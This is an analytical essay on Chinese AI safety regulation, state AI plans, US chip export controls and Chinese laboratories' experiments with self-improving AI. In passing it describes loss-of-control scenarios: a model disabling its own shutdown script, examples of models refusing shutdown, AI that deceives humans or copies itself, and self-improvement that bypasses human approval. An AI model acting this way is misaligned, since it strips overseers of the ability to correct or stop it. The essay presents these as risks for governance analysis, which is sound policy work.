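TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) states that its purpose is to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023 at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas investment programme. The initiative's English text calls on research and development entities to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It also states that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, "have equal rights to develop and use AI".

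The phrase "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下) reappears unchanged in the 2026 framework, under the principle of preventing loss of control. In 2023, developers had to ensure this control, but in 2026 the phrase describes the purpose of a whole system of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. This strengthens the commitment by giving the state more to do, but it also makes it less clear who has failed if a company loses control of a model.

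The second phrase, often read as a Chinese objection to limits, is an objection to unequal limits. An agreement that let American laboratories build a system but forbade Chinese ones to would plainly breach it. If a ceiling applied to everybody, all countries would still have the same right to develop AI up to the same point. The initiative also opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, so its drafters were mainly thinking of chip controls and did not consider whether a country might have a right to build something that nobody could control.

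The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Its principles include respect for sovereignty, 发展导向 ("development orientation") and 安全可控 ("safe and controllable"). The last two pair the same ideas as the initiative, but in shorter phrases that leave more room for interpretation. The plan's safety section proposes risk assessments, graded management, sharing of threat information and emergency mechanisms. It also calls for research to make AI more transparent and explainable, and for ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse.

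Most of the plan is about spreading AI through computing infrastructure, open data, industrial uses and help for developing countries. Neither text defines a forbidden system or sets penalties for governments or companies that ignore it. The initiative supports talks at the United Nations on an international body for AI governance. Such a body might eventually do both.

Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun described the 2026 version of the framework as a set of recommendations on technical safeguards and governance the day after its release, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). In the same briefing, he called for prompt measures to stop AI "getting out of control".

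### The rules that bind companies

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services are the main binding rules on AI models in China. The Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued them in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. Article 2 applies them to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering such a service to the public.

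The exemption was deliberately added after the Cyberspace Administration published a draft for comment in April 2023. That draft covered the development as well as the use of generative AI products for the public. The exemption gave laboratories more certainty that they could experiment freely. Because it is part of a regulation, the later safety frameworks, which are guidance, cannot remove it.

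Article 17 requires services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Regulators can order corrections and suspend a service whose provider refuses to comply. According to Outlook India, Chinese companies delayed chatbot launches for months in 2023 while the Cyberspace Administration finished the rules, then released several major products once the rules were in force.

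Those delays show that the Chinese state can hold back AI companies. But the delays applied only to releases, and laboratories could have kept training models in the meantime. Recursive self-improvement would happen inside the laboratory, before release. If a company keeps its best system for its own researchers, the Interim Measures do not require an assessment, a filing or a notice.

China therefore regulates commercial services and leaves internal frontier research largely free. A ceiling would mainly restrict that research instead. Beijing could adopt one and keep its present rules, but it would have to regulate research that it chose to exempt in 2023.

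In the technical standards behind the measures, TC260 has written rules that inspectors can apply. In February 2024 it published basic security requirements for generative AI services, which companies used to prepare their assessments. Among other tests, a company had to compile at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample. The annex lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates socialist values.

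In the same document, TC260 told companies to be cautious about AI that might be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself (自我改造). It thus mentioned self-modification seven months before the first framework, in a document that developers had to work with. TC260 set no test or pass mark for these abilities, partly because it is much easier to count refusals than to measure whether a model could improve itself, and partly because it was more anxious to control other things.

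China has begun to write firmer rules for AI agents. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the state planning commission and the industry ministry issued a policy that identifies "operational loss of control" as a security risk. According to Outlook India, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should make the final decisions.

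China has also started drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Brian Tse of the research group Concordia AI said would be the first in the world. The agent identity standard that OhmyNews mentions has the prefix GB/Z, which marks it as guidance. Mandatory standards have the prefix GB, and Chinese law forbids companies to sell or provide products and services that fail to meet them. The agent safety standard could therefore turn some of the framework's advice into law. However, it would most naturally cover agents that companies supply to customers, so it may leave the same gap as the Interim Measures.

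### Statutes, emergencies and ethics reviews

The Cybersecurity Law ranks above all of these rules because the legislature passed it. An amendment adopted in October 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026 added an article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting basic research, algorithms, training data and computing infrastructure, and to improving ethical rules, strengthening risk monitoring and supervising safety. It imposes no duty on developers and has no penalty of its own, but it gives regulators a statutory basis for stricter rules and a reason to promote the technology.

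The national emergency plan, which the Party leadership and the State Council revised in February 2025, lists AI safety among the risks that the authorities should prepare for. This puts AI in the same planning system as natural disasters, epidemics and cyberattacks, with officials on duty and chains of command. The plan does not describe an AI emergency, so a local official could reasonably wonder whether a model that disabled its own shutdown script was an emergency or a software fault. Emergency planning also begins only after something has gone wrong, which is too late if nobody can stop the system.

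China has no general AI law, which would be the obvious place to set a limit on superintelligence or self-improving AI. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both included a draft AI law for submission to the legislature. The 2025 plan omitted it and referred only to advancing legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. This suggests that the government preferred to regulate particular problems one at a time, which gives officials flexibility while the technology changes.

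In August 2023, a group of Chinese lawyers led by a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model AI law that shows one possible form for such a law. Companies would need a licence to develop or provide the kinds of AI on a "negative list", and only a simpler filing for everything else. This closely resembles a limit on AI capability that leaves commercial AI alone, because the state could add one kind of system to the list without changing the rules for the rest. The model law is only an expert proposal, however, and listing a system would not ban it, since the state could still grant a licence.

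The trial measures on ethics reviews in science and technology, in force since December 2023, require institutions that do sensitive research in fields including AI to set up ethics committees. Outside experts must also review the committee's decisions on a list of the most sensitive work, which includes research on highly autonomous decision systems for settings that involve risks to safety or health, and on algorithms that can mobilise public opinion. These rules apply before release, so they cover some internal research. But the list does not include recursive self-improvement, and a system that designs better AI would not obviously count as a decision system for a dangerous setting.

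### Threshold, body and consequence

The table applies the three requirements for a ceiling to each document.

| Document | Threshold | Responsible body | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | None | None yet; supports UN talks on one | None |
| Interim Measures, 2023 | Offering generative AI to the public | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Correction orders, suspension of the service |
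| Ethics review measures, 2023 | Listed kinds of research | The institution's committee, then outside experts | Research needs approval to proceed |
| Safety framework 1.0, 2024 | Unspecified level of computing or reasoning for registration | Not specified | None |
| Emergency plan, 2025 | Undefined AI safety risk | Party and government authorities | Emergency response |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | None | None with enforcement powers | None |
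| Safety framework 2.0, 2025 | Risk grades, without a limit on capability | Not specified | None |
| Cybersecurity Law's AI article, 2026 | None | The state in general | None |
| Agent policy, May 2026 | "Operational loss of control", unmeasured | Three ministries and regulators | No specific penalty reported |
| Safety framework 3.0, 2026 | Risk grades, partly by level of intelligence | Companies, with regulators checking | None of its own |

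Only the Interim Measures and the ethics review measures meet all three requirements, and neither sets a threshold for superintelligence or self-improvement. The documents that describe AI escaping control have no legal consequences, and those that do have them were written for other problems. The lack of a binding limit is only weak evidence that Beijing opposes one, because governments usually write guidance before law, and TC260 took only two years to move from describing a distant scenario to giving examples of models refusing to shut down. But no known Chinese rule would stop a laboratory from building a superintelligence and keeping it to itself.

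The ethics review measures are the quickest legal route to a rule on self-improving AI, because the science ministry can revise the list of research that needs outside expert review without waiting for a new statute. It could add research on systems that develop their own successors without human approval, which would give legal force to much of the red line on self-improvement that Chinese scientists signed in Beijing in 2024. Enforcement would be the weak point, because the laboratory would appoint the committee that first reviews a project, and the outside experts would see only the research that the laboratory chose to submit.

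## State plans for AI development

The Chinese state encourages and partly funds the laboratory research that its regulators leave largely free. State plans are a better guide than speeches to what Beijing wants from AI, because they set dates and quantities that ministries and local governments can be held to. Nearly all of these targets concern how widely people use AI. The plans also include general intelligence, but without a date, and analysts disagree about how much it matters to the leadership.

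The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017 aimed to make China the world's leading AI power by 2030 and to gain a "first mover advantage" (先发优势), according to Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) in *China's Advanced AI Research*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They read the second goal as implying an ever-wider gap between China and less capable countries, because AI may learn to produce better versions of itself. If the planners did mean that, Beijing was thinking about the strategic value of self-improving AI nine years before TC260 wrote about it. But the phrase could equally refer to the usual benefits of being first, such as patents, customers and influence over technical standards.

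### AI Plus

In August 2025 the State Council issued its main instructions for the AI Plus programme, which is meant to spread AI through six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. The target is for adoption of new-generation smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, when AI should also be an important source of economic growth. By 2035 China should have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society".

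Local governments have turned these national targets into their own. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), the city's five-year AI plan, repeats the 90 per cent figure and adds a target of more than 250 billion yuan for the core AI industry. That is over a quarter of the value of the national core AI industry in September 2025. The industry ministry put that value at more than 900 billion yuan and counted over 5,300 AI companies, according to the think tank CCID. Nationally, the state expects AI-related industries to exceed 10 trillion yuan ($1.47 trillion) during the 2026–2030 plan (China Daily's *15th Five-Year Plan*). "AI-related" is a wider category than "core", so the two national figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

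Officials could meet all of these targets without superintelligence. A 90 per cent adoption rate measures how many people or firms use an agent, and an agent that books appointments counts as much as one that designs aircraft. A limit on AI capabilities set well above those of today's products would therefore not stop officials from meeting the headline targets.

A ceiling is more likely to affect the first of the six fields. The State Council wants AI to create a new way of doing research and speed up major discoveries "from 0 to 1", meaning original work rather than improvements to other people's. It also wants large models built for science. These models, like the automated laboratories that Di Dongsheng praises, could be used to design AI, so a rule against self-improvement would have to specify which automated research it covers.

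### One sentence on AGI

The outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, followed in March 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Stanford University project, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in the outline, against six in the 2021 plan. Only one passage on AI concerns AGI. It encourages innovation in multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world) and swarm intelligence, and calls for "exploring development paths for AGI" (探索通用人工智能发展路径). The next sentence calls for general-purpose large models (通用大模型) and industry-specific models to develop in parallel.

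The wording supports Qian's reading of the two sentences as separate tracks. General-purpose large models are already on sale, so there is no need to explore paths to them. The drafters want companies to use these models in valuable settings and improve them through use. Xinhua, the official news agency, also used the stronger English term "artificial general intelligence" in its report on the draft outline, *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026).

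Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, prefers the term's other meaning, "general-purpose AI", in the DigiChina forum. Hannas and colleagues offer a third reading. In hundreds of Chinese documents, they found that 通用人工智能 generally meant a search for more broadly capable AI, which might turn out weaker than human intelligence, equal to it or stronger. This reading fits the outline best because it explains why the drafters distinguished the term from today's large models, and it doesn't commit them to a machine that matches people. A translator at Xinhua would naturally have used the standard English equivalent whichever meaning the drafters intended.

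"Explore" is a weak verb, however one translates the noun. The outline also calls for officials to "explore" spring and autumn holidays for schoolchildren. By contrast, it calls for them to "comprehensively implement" (全面实施) AI Plus and to use "extraordinary measures" (超常规措施) to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips. Costigan points out that the government work report, which came out at the same time and sets priorities for a single year, does not mention AGI.

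The outline's AI chapters do not mention superintelligence. Their section on regulation calls for safety assessments, risk management throughout a system's life and emergency response, but the only abuses it singles out for punishment are ordinary ones, such as deepfakes and leaks of private data. The outline also calls for a system to evaluate models' capabilities. This appears among the measures for improving models, so it is probably meant for ranking their performance, but a state would need a similar system to enforce a limit on capabilities.

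### What the plans are for

Many analysts conclude that Beijing wants useful AI everywhere and is not pursuing superintelligence. The dated targets are their best evidence, and people close to the system describe the same priorities. Qian cites Gong Ke, head of a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, who considers spreading AI to everyone more important for China than the grand narrative of AGI. Huawei founder Ren Zhengfei says that China uses AI to solve practical problems while Americans pursue philosophical ones. An article in China Electronics News (2026) describes AI Plus as essentially "application-oriented" (以应用为导向). Yang Jianlei, whose essay in the Party press dismissed the idea of AI as digital life, wants policy to favour light, specialised models and warns against "large-model worship" (大模型崇拜), the blind pursuit of ever more parameters.

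Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) that general intelligence has been a state goal since 2017, when the State Council's plan listed "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" among its research subjects. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to venture into uncharted areas of AI, and in April 2025 he told the Politburo to seize the initiative and win the advantage. Johnson sees frontier research and the spread of AI through the economy as two parts of one strategy, in which deployment brings growth and political legitimacy and breakthroughs give the state control over general intelligence.

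Some of the strongest evidence of Chinese state support for AGI comes from local governments. The city of Beijing and two national ministries backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 to build "general intelligent agents" with core human cognitive abilities, a goal close to AGI in the American sense. In 2023 the city issued measures that called for new paths to AGI through embodied and brain-inspired systems, with pooled computing power and public datasets. Shanghai followed in April 2025 with a programme that also covered scientific, spatial and group intelligence.

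Hannas and colleagues found similar variety in their survey of about 30 Chinese organisations. Besides machine learning, they describe research on brain-inspired AI, which tries to reproduce how brains work, and on brain–computer interfaces, which connect people to machines and might increase the abilities of both. The 2017 plan names all three fields. A state that takes general intelligence seriously but does not know how to reach it would probably fund several routes at once, but so would any state with a large research budget, since brain–computer interfaces also have medical uses.

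Johnson stretches some of the other evidence. He counts a June 2025 industry ministry meeting on "general large models" as a step towards AGI, although the Five-Year Plan drafters later distinguished those models from AGI. One of his local examples is an Inner Mongolian competition in applying 通用人工智能, which opened alongside a centre for integrating general AI with industry and whose organisers were presumably looking for useful software. He also quotes the chief executive of Alibaba on superintelligence as a sign of what the Party-state believes, although a company's ambitions are not a state plan. And because he describes agents and foundation models as "applied AGI", the adoption targets support his side almost by definition.

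The two readings are largely compatible. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". In her account, state-backed laboratories interpret AI Plus creatively to justify research on general intelligence, and their ideas then reach national plans. The list of technologies in the Five-Year Plan closely follows what leading Chinese scientists had already said about the path to AGI. On this view, the state hasn't decided whether to pursue AGI, but AI Plus, its diffusion programme, funds some of the research towards it.

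Documents alone are unlikely to settle the argument, since both sides can quote the same ones. How scarce chips are used would be better evidence. Under the outline, officials are to study the case for building ultra-large computing clusters. If the state built one and reserved most of it for a few laboratories training ever larger models, while hospitals and factories waited for computing power, that would support Johnson's view. If the cluster mostly ran existing models for businesses and government offices, that would support the diffusion reading. A dated capability target for AGI, like those already set for adoption, or a central budget for automated AI research would also be hard to explain as diffusion.

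How much Beijing would give up by accepting a limit on AI capabilities depends partly on its goals. If it wants only to spread the use of AI, it would lose little. If it wants general intelligence under its own control, it could still accept a limit above the human level but would resist one below it.

### The shortage of chips

The China Electronics News article admits that some of China's technology is still catching up and that the country does not have enough computing power. American export rules are a large part of the reason. They restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, but they did not clearly cover renting the chips. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously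 advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside the rules because no chip changed hands. A Chinese company could therefore train a model on American chips in a third country.

BIS moved to close this route on 16 November 2026. Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give a company from China or another country on a restricted list computing power above a threshold. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed that the rule adds up across linked sites (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). TechCrunch calculated that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Leading laboratories train their models on tens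 of thousands of such chips or more.

The rule also applies when the customer is a middleman that trains or provides models for a Chinese company. Data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, unless the recipient is an American company that meets reporting requirements. BIS also made it harder for chip factories to produce advanced chips for designers that Washington has not approved. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November. Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen the same day.

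Two days earlier, China's commerce ministry had said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). That week Trump made a friendlier offer, suggesting that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, but only once they were no longer the most advanced, which would by design keep China behind.

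Beijing's response is to make its own chips and use the existing ones better. The outline calls for hardware and software that are "independent and controllable" (自主可控), and for the government to buy computing services and more home-grown technology. Charles Sun of Yale writes in the DigiChina forum that the finance ministry has proposed a 20 per cent price advantage for domestic products when officials compare bids, and that subsidies have reportedly halved electricity costs at some data centres using Chinese processors. Companies have responded without being ordered to. Alibaba Cloud has shipped hundreds of thousands of its own AI chips, and Zhipu adapted its models to chips from Huawei and Cambricon before the plan was final.

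Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in the same forum that the state can do little more to speed up chip engineering, so it is trying to waste less computing capacity. The outline calls for a national network that sends work to idle data centres, and for tighter control over where local governments build new ones. Schaefer cites CAICT's estimate that China uses about 28 per cent of its cloud capacity, compared with roughly 60 per cent in the United States. Better use would ease the computing shortage for AI Plus, but many small, scattered data centres are much less suitable for training large models than one large cluster.

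### A limit seen from behind

The November rule has much of what a limit on AI needs. It sets a threshold in computing power and puts one agency in charge of decisions, and data centres that ignore it can lose future supplies. It also exempts some commercial AI, namely the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. But it binds only one side, and its stated purpose is to protect American national security. In its announcement, BIS (2026) calls the United States "the global leader" in the technology. Chinese officials already have this example of a limit when American officials or executives propose limits on advanced AI.

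A mutual ceiling on AI would require the leading country to give up advances it would expect to reach first. The trailing country's loss would depend on how high the ceiling is and whether it can still get the chips to reach it. A ceiling at the current American level, with export controls still in force, would keep China behind, which was Zhang Xiaorong's objection to the American slowdown plan.

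A ceiling some way above the American level would have the opposite effect, because the United States would have to stop there and China could eventually catch up. This would matter most if Hannas and colleagues are right that self-improvement produces a gap that never stops widening. The country behind would then have more reason than the leader to want self-improvement stopped, as long as it could be sure that the leader had stopped.

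A limit on the computing power of a single training run would constrain American laboratories first, because they have more chips. The Five-Year Plan directs Chinese engineers towards more efficient training methods, so they might then build equally capable models below the limit, and Washington could reasonably object that it had limited only its own laboratories. A limit on what models can do would avoid that problem, but capabilities are harder to measure than computing power.

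AI Plus also gives Beijing a reason to oppose enforcing AI limits by restricting chip sales. The chips that train a frontier model can also run the agents needed for 90 per cent adoption, so a shortage would keep a country from meeting its commercial targets as well as from doing the forbidden research. Inspecting the largest training runs would interfere much less with AI Plus, but it would show foreigners how much computing power China has while Washington is trying to reduce it.

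## What Chinese AI companies and laboratories do about self-improvement

The chip shortage has pushed Chinese companies towards a form of self-improvement in which models rewrite the software that trains and runs AI, so that the processors the companies can get do more work. Several have done this and report gains that look substantial, but their executives promise much more in speeches and fundraising documents.

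### What the companies promise

At Alibaba's cloud conference in September 2025, chief executive Wu Yongming described three stages of progress toward superintelligence, in which AI first learns from people, then acts on its own to help them, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. He placed the industry in the second stage. Johnson quotes him as calling AGI "a certainty" and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

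Wu's argument for the third stage, as Qian summarises it, is that a model learns only what people have already expressed, however much text it reads. An AI at work in the physical world would instead keep receiving new information, which it could use to build its own training infrastructure, improve its data and redesign its own architecture. Nobody has built such a system. Alibaba rents out computing power and had promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, so Wu had a commercial reason to predict ever-growing demand.

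Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, has called self-improvement "a very plain idea". At a Beijing conference in January 2026, he said the shift to models that learn by themselves was already happening gradually. If he is right, there may be no clear moment when a company starts a self-improvement loop, so a rule against starting one would be hard to apply.

Investors like the idea of self-improving AI. According to *一天造300万个沙盒，10万张卡自己写系统*, an October 2026 survey by the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网, putting "Self-Training" in a start-up's pitch adds at least a fifth to its valuation. The figure is probably half a joke, but it is a reason to read company announcements with care.

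Z.ai, still known in China as Zhipu, has made the most specific promise. On 31 August 2026 its founder and chief scientist, Tang Jie, told investors that the next flagship model, GLM-6.0, would be "fully self-training" (完全自训练). 凤凰网's *智谱要用50亿美元织一张网* (2026) reports that the model would handle the whole process itself, from pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data, to post-training, in which developers refine it for particular tasks. Critics had said that Z.ai could only do post-training, and the company replied that its next base model was already under way, according to 每经网's *智谱回应“只会后训练”质疑* (2026).

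Two weeks later Z.ai raised $5 billion, about $2 billion from new shares and $3 billion from convertible bonds (Reuters' *China's Z.AI raises $5 billion through share, convertible bond sales*). According to Global Times' *Z.AI raises $5 billion via share sale, bond issuance*, the filing allocates 60 per cent of the money, roughly $3 billion, to the next GLM models, the self-training system, and computing resources for both training and serving customers. Some Chinese coverage said that the full 60 per cent would go to recursive self-improvement, but Z.ai has not published how much is for self-training alone.

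凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) describes the filing's three-part plan. Models would produce their own training data by playing against each other, and rule checks, test runs, reviews by other models and spot checks by people would filter the results. Agents would turn real work into practice tasks, attempt them and write the programs that mark the answers. Models would also improve the software that trains and serves them. Each GLM model would then train in an environment that its predecessor had built.

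### What Z.ai has shown

Z.ai has published results mainly for the third part. On 17 September Tang announced that an agent running on GLM-5.3 had set up the service that delivers a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, to customers. The agent did most of the work in two weeks, on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made processors. Throughput, the amount of work the system does in a given time, reached 3.2 times that of the first working version. 雷峰网 adds that the cost per unit of text matched that of mainstream Nvidia hardware.

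According to Tang, the agent usually got stuck because it did not know why a change had made things worse, and rarely because it could not write code. A full test of the system took hours, and a result such as "throughput fell by 20 per cent" did not show which layer had failed or what to try next. The engineers therefore built small, quick checks that the agent could run itself to find out whether a calculation was correct, where the time was going, and which option was faster under which conditions.

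With those checks, the agent found faults that a human specialist might have taken a long time to trace. In one case, a step that moved data between processors was meant to run alongside other work but never had, because one part of the program was blocking another. Fixing this cut the overhead from more than 30 per cent to less than 1 per cent. In another case, some code was doing the same calculation four times, and rewriting it made it 1.71 times as fast.

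These engineering gains look more impressive because the first version had a lot of room for improvement. The software for Chinese processors was immature, with missing components and documentation so poor that engineers often had to guess. A faster service also doesn't make the model more intelligent, and Tang didn't claim that it does. He wrote that Z.ai was still far from recursive self-improvement but that "the smallest loop already exists", since the model improves the system that runs it. People still set the goals, build the checks and review every high-risk change.

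The loop would become more significant if the model's engineering work also trained its successor, and Tang says it can. Every task an agent completes, together with the checks used to grade it, could become a training exercise for the next model, according to Yicai's *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现* (2026). To demonstrate this, Z.ai would have to show that a GLM model trained on such exercises improved the system more than its predecessor had, and it has not published that comparison.

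In late October, Tang and colleagues at Tsinghua published a second result, HarnessPro. A harness is the software around a model that writes its prompts, gives it tools and limits its spending. HarnessPro leaves the model unchanged and uses agents to improve the harness. One agent diagnoses weaknesses, another invents tests, and others rewrite the code. The agents have no access to the answers of the benchmark the team uses to measure success. 雷峰网 reports that the pass rate on difficult programming tasks rose while the cost of each task fell by 53 per cent.

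Z.ai also measures whether its models can train other models. Its model card for *GLM-5.3* lists PostTrainBench, a test in which an agent tries to improve a small base model through post-training. Z.ai ran the test itself, averaged three attempts and altered some of the checks, so its score is not strictly comparable with other laboratories'. But a regulator seeking an early measure of automated AI research could start with a test like this.

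### The other laboratories

The other Chinese companies have each automated a different part of the work. Many of their figures concern sandboxes, isolated computing environments where an agent can make mistakes without damaging anything else.

| Company | What the AI or the system does | Published figures |
|---|---|---|
| ModelBest | Writes ForgeTrain, software for pre-training large models | Matched Nvidia's Megatron-LM in 8 hours and overtook it in 2.5 days |
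| ModelBest | Writes ForgeKernel, the low-level code that connects models to chips | 1.6 to 5 times the runner-up's speed-up on Huawei's Ascend 950 series |
| MiniMax | M2.7 runs training experiments and revises its own harness | 30 to 50 per cent of the research workflow; internal test scores up 30 per cent after more than 100 rounds |
| DeepSeek | DSec creates sandboxes for training agents | About 3 million sandboxes a day on 30,000 processor cores |
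| Moonshot | An agent watches training runs and restores them after a failure | Chooses among 26 recovery plans |
| Moonshot | AgentEnv supplies sandboxes for training and testing | More than 51 million sandboxes in total |

ModelBest's result is the most impressive as programming and the closest to model training. The company estimates that three to five first-rate engineers would have needed at least six months to write ForgeTrain. 雷峰网 describes the figure for ForgeKernel once as a lead over the second-placed entry in a ranking and once as a lead over code written by top engineers, and these may not be the same. ModelBest's engineers now spend their time setting standards and writing the tests, much as Z.ai's do.

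MiniMax comes closest to claiming that a model took part in its own training. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes the company's article on M2.7, *Early Echoes of Self-Evolution*, in which the model updates its memory and builds skills while running reinforcement-learning experiments, and the experience feeds back into its learning. MiniMax chose and ran the tests itself, and a model that does up to half of a researcher's workflow still leaves at least half to the researcher. Qian reports that MiniMax had earlier claimed, in February 2026, that AI was writing 80 per cent of its newly committed code. That figure doesn't show how much faster the research went, since someone still has to decide what the code should do.

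The DeepSeek and Moonshot sandbox counts measure how many experiments a system can support. They are evidence of large-scale trial and error, but little evidence of how much of the design the AI does. DeepSeek's open-source harness is more relevant to control. It divides an agent's tools, logs and even its core program into plug-ins, so the agent can replace parts of itself while it runs and undo a change that goes wrong. The underlying mechanism has run for four years in Koishi, an open-source chatbot framework with more than 4,000 user-written plug-ins. Being able to undo a change helps with safety only if a person or a check notices that the change was bad.

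雷峰网 concludes that no Chinese company yet dares to let AI really rewrite the weights of a base model, the numbers that store what the model has learned. On the five-level scale in the Chinese preprint of September, leading companies' systems around the world are mostly between the first level, where AI carries out improvements that people designed, and the second, where it starts to choose them. There are a few early examples of the third and fourth levels in software engineering and scientific discovery. The fully closed loop at the fifth level exists only in a few restricted laboratory prototypes.

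American companies seem to be slightly further along. 凤凰网's September article cites OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-5.6 Sol, given only vague instructions, ran the entire post-training of a small model called Luna. But the article says that no company claims to have achieved full self-training, and that the industry is mostly at proofs of concept and half-closed loops. It also lists obstacles that more chips would not remove. A model may overrate its own work, training on other models' output may degrade it, as TC260 has also warned, and its values may drift from one round to the next.

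### A slow loop through the world, or a fast one through software

Unlike the software loop that American laboratories have in mind, the physical loop that many Chinese scientists and executives prefer could not run inside a data centre at machine speed. Zhang Peng, Z.ai's chief executive, describes building a "brain" that understands language, images and the physical world, and then giving it hands and feet. The system acts, observes the result and adjusts its model accordingly. Qian judges this loop larger than the American one and far slower to complete.

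She also offers an explanation that doesn't depend on philosophy. If software that writes software is the way to AGI, the country with the most chips has a huge advantage. China lacks chips but has factories, robots and long experience, so a theory in which those matter more is attractive there. Local governments have already paid for boot camps where hundreds of robots practise physical tasks to generate training data.

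There is much less evidence that the physical loop works. *The Last AI Built by Humans*, the September paper that set out the five levels, itself predicts that robotics and scientific discovery will be harder than software engineering, according to CNA. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a preprint on self-improving robots, examined the test protocols of seven systems and found that five did not establish that an improvement carried over from one task to another. A robot that gets better at folding one kind of shirt by practising on it has not necessarily become better at learning.

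Since Qian published her account in the spring of 2026, most of the published Chinese results have come from software. Z.ai, ModelBest and MiniMax all report AI improving code in days or weeks. Qian's own examples included a software result from the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, which said in September 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network architectures in two days. The physical loop remains a long-term ambition for many Chinese laboratories, but their current practice increasingly resembles that of American laboratories.

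The difference would still matter for a rule for three reasons, the first of which is time. Robots wear out and factory trials can't be rushed, so inspectors would have months to notice that a physical loop was working. ModelBest's AI overtook an established training framework in two and a half days, which would leave most governments little time to respond.

Second, products learn from use. If a fleet of delivery robots sends its records back to the manufacturer and the next model trains on them, the robots have in a sense improved themselves. A rule on self-improvement broad enough to cover this would stop ordinary updates to the machines that AI Plus is meant to spread. *Who Improves the Robot?* distinguishes running an existing improvement procedure from changing that procedure (for example, its objective, its update rule or the way it selects new versions) and keeping the change for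 later rounds. A rule could allow the first and require human approval for the second.

That distinction would exempt the delivery robots, but probably also ForgeTrain and Z.ai's agent. A training framework that does the same calculations faster does not change the procedure, although it lets a laboratory run more experiments with the same chips. A limit on self-improvement that ignored gains in speed could therefore miss much of what Chinese laboratories are now achieving, but covering those gains would restrict a lot of routine engineering.

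The third reason is that a rule may have to cover both secret research before release and public products to capture the whole self-improvement loop. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an essay in an American newsletter on AI research, argues that American laboratories take months to release their models while Chinese ones use that time to keep improving theirs. If self-improvement turns out to need data from users, faster releases could greatly favour the Chinese companies. Most of China's binding rules cover only public products, so they would miss the part of the loop that happens before release.

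### Promises, thresholds and grades

Z.ai's management has said that the greatest difficulty in full self-training is whether a model can judge its own work, decide when to stop training and correct its own mistakes. People now keep control of training by making those decisions themselves. Z.ai's Zhang Peng signed the Beijing red line against AI improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance, but the company is working to make the assistance unnecessary. The plan could still comply if people approved each new model and did some of the work, as the filing's spot checks suggest they would. But if a model could reliably decide when to stop training, any company would be tempted to let it. Tang seems aware of the problem. In November he called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and argued that it would create new risks for human oversight, according to *China's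 self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026).

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese firms, including Zhipu, made safety commitments. They promised, among other things, to set up risk management teams, test models adversarially, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about how their models work and support research on frontier safety. The commitments contain no threshold at which a company must stop. Zhipu had gone further at the AI summit in Seoul that May, when it joined Western and Asian companies in promising to define what level of risk is intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. That promise is voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds, but it is the closest any major Chinese developer has come to accepting a conditional limit on its own research.

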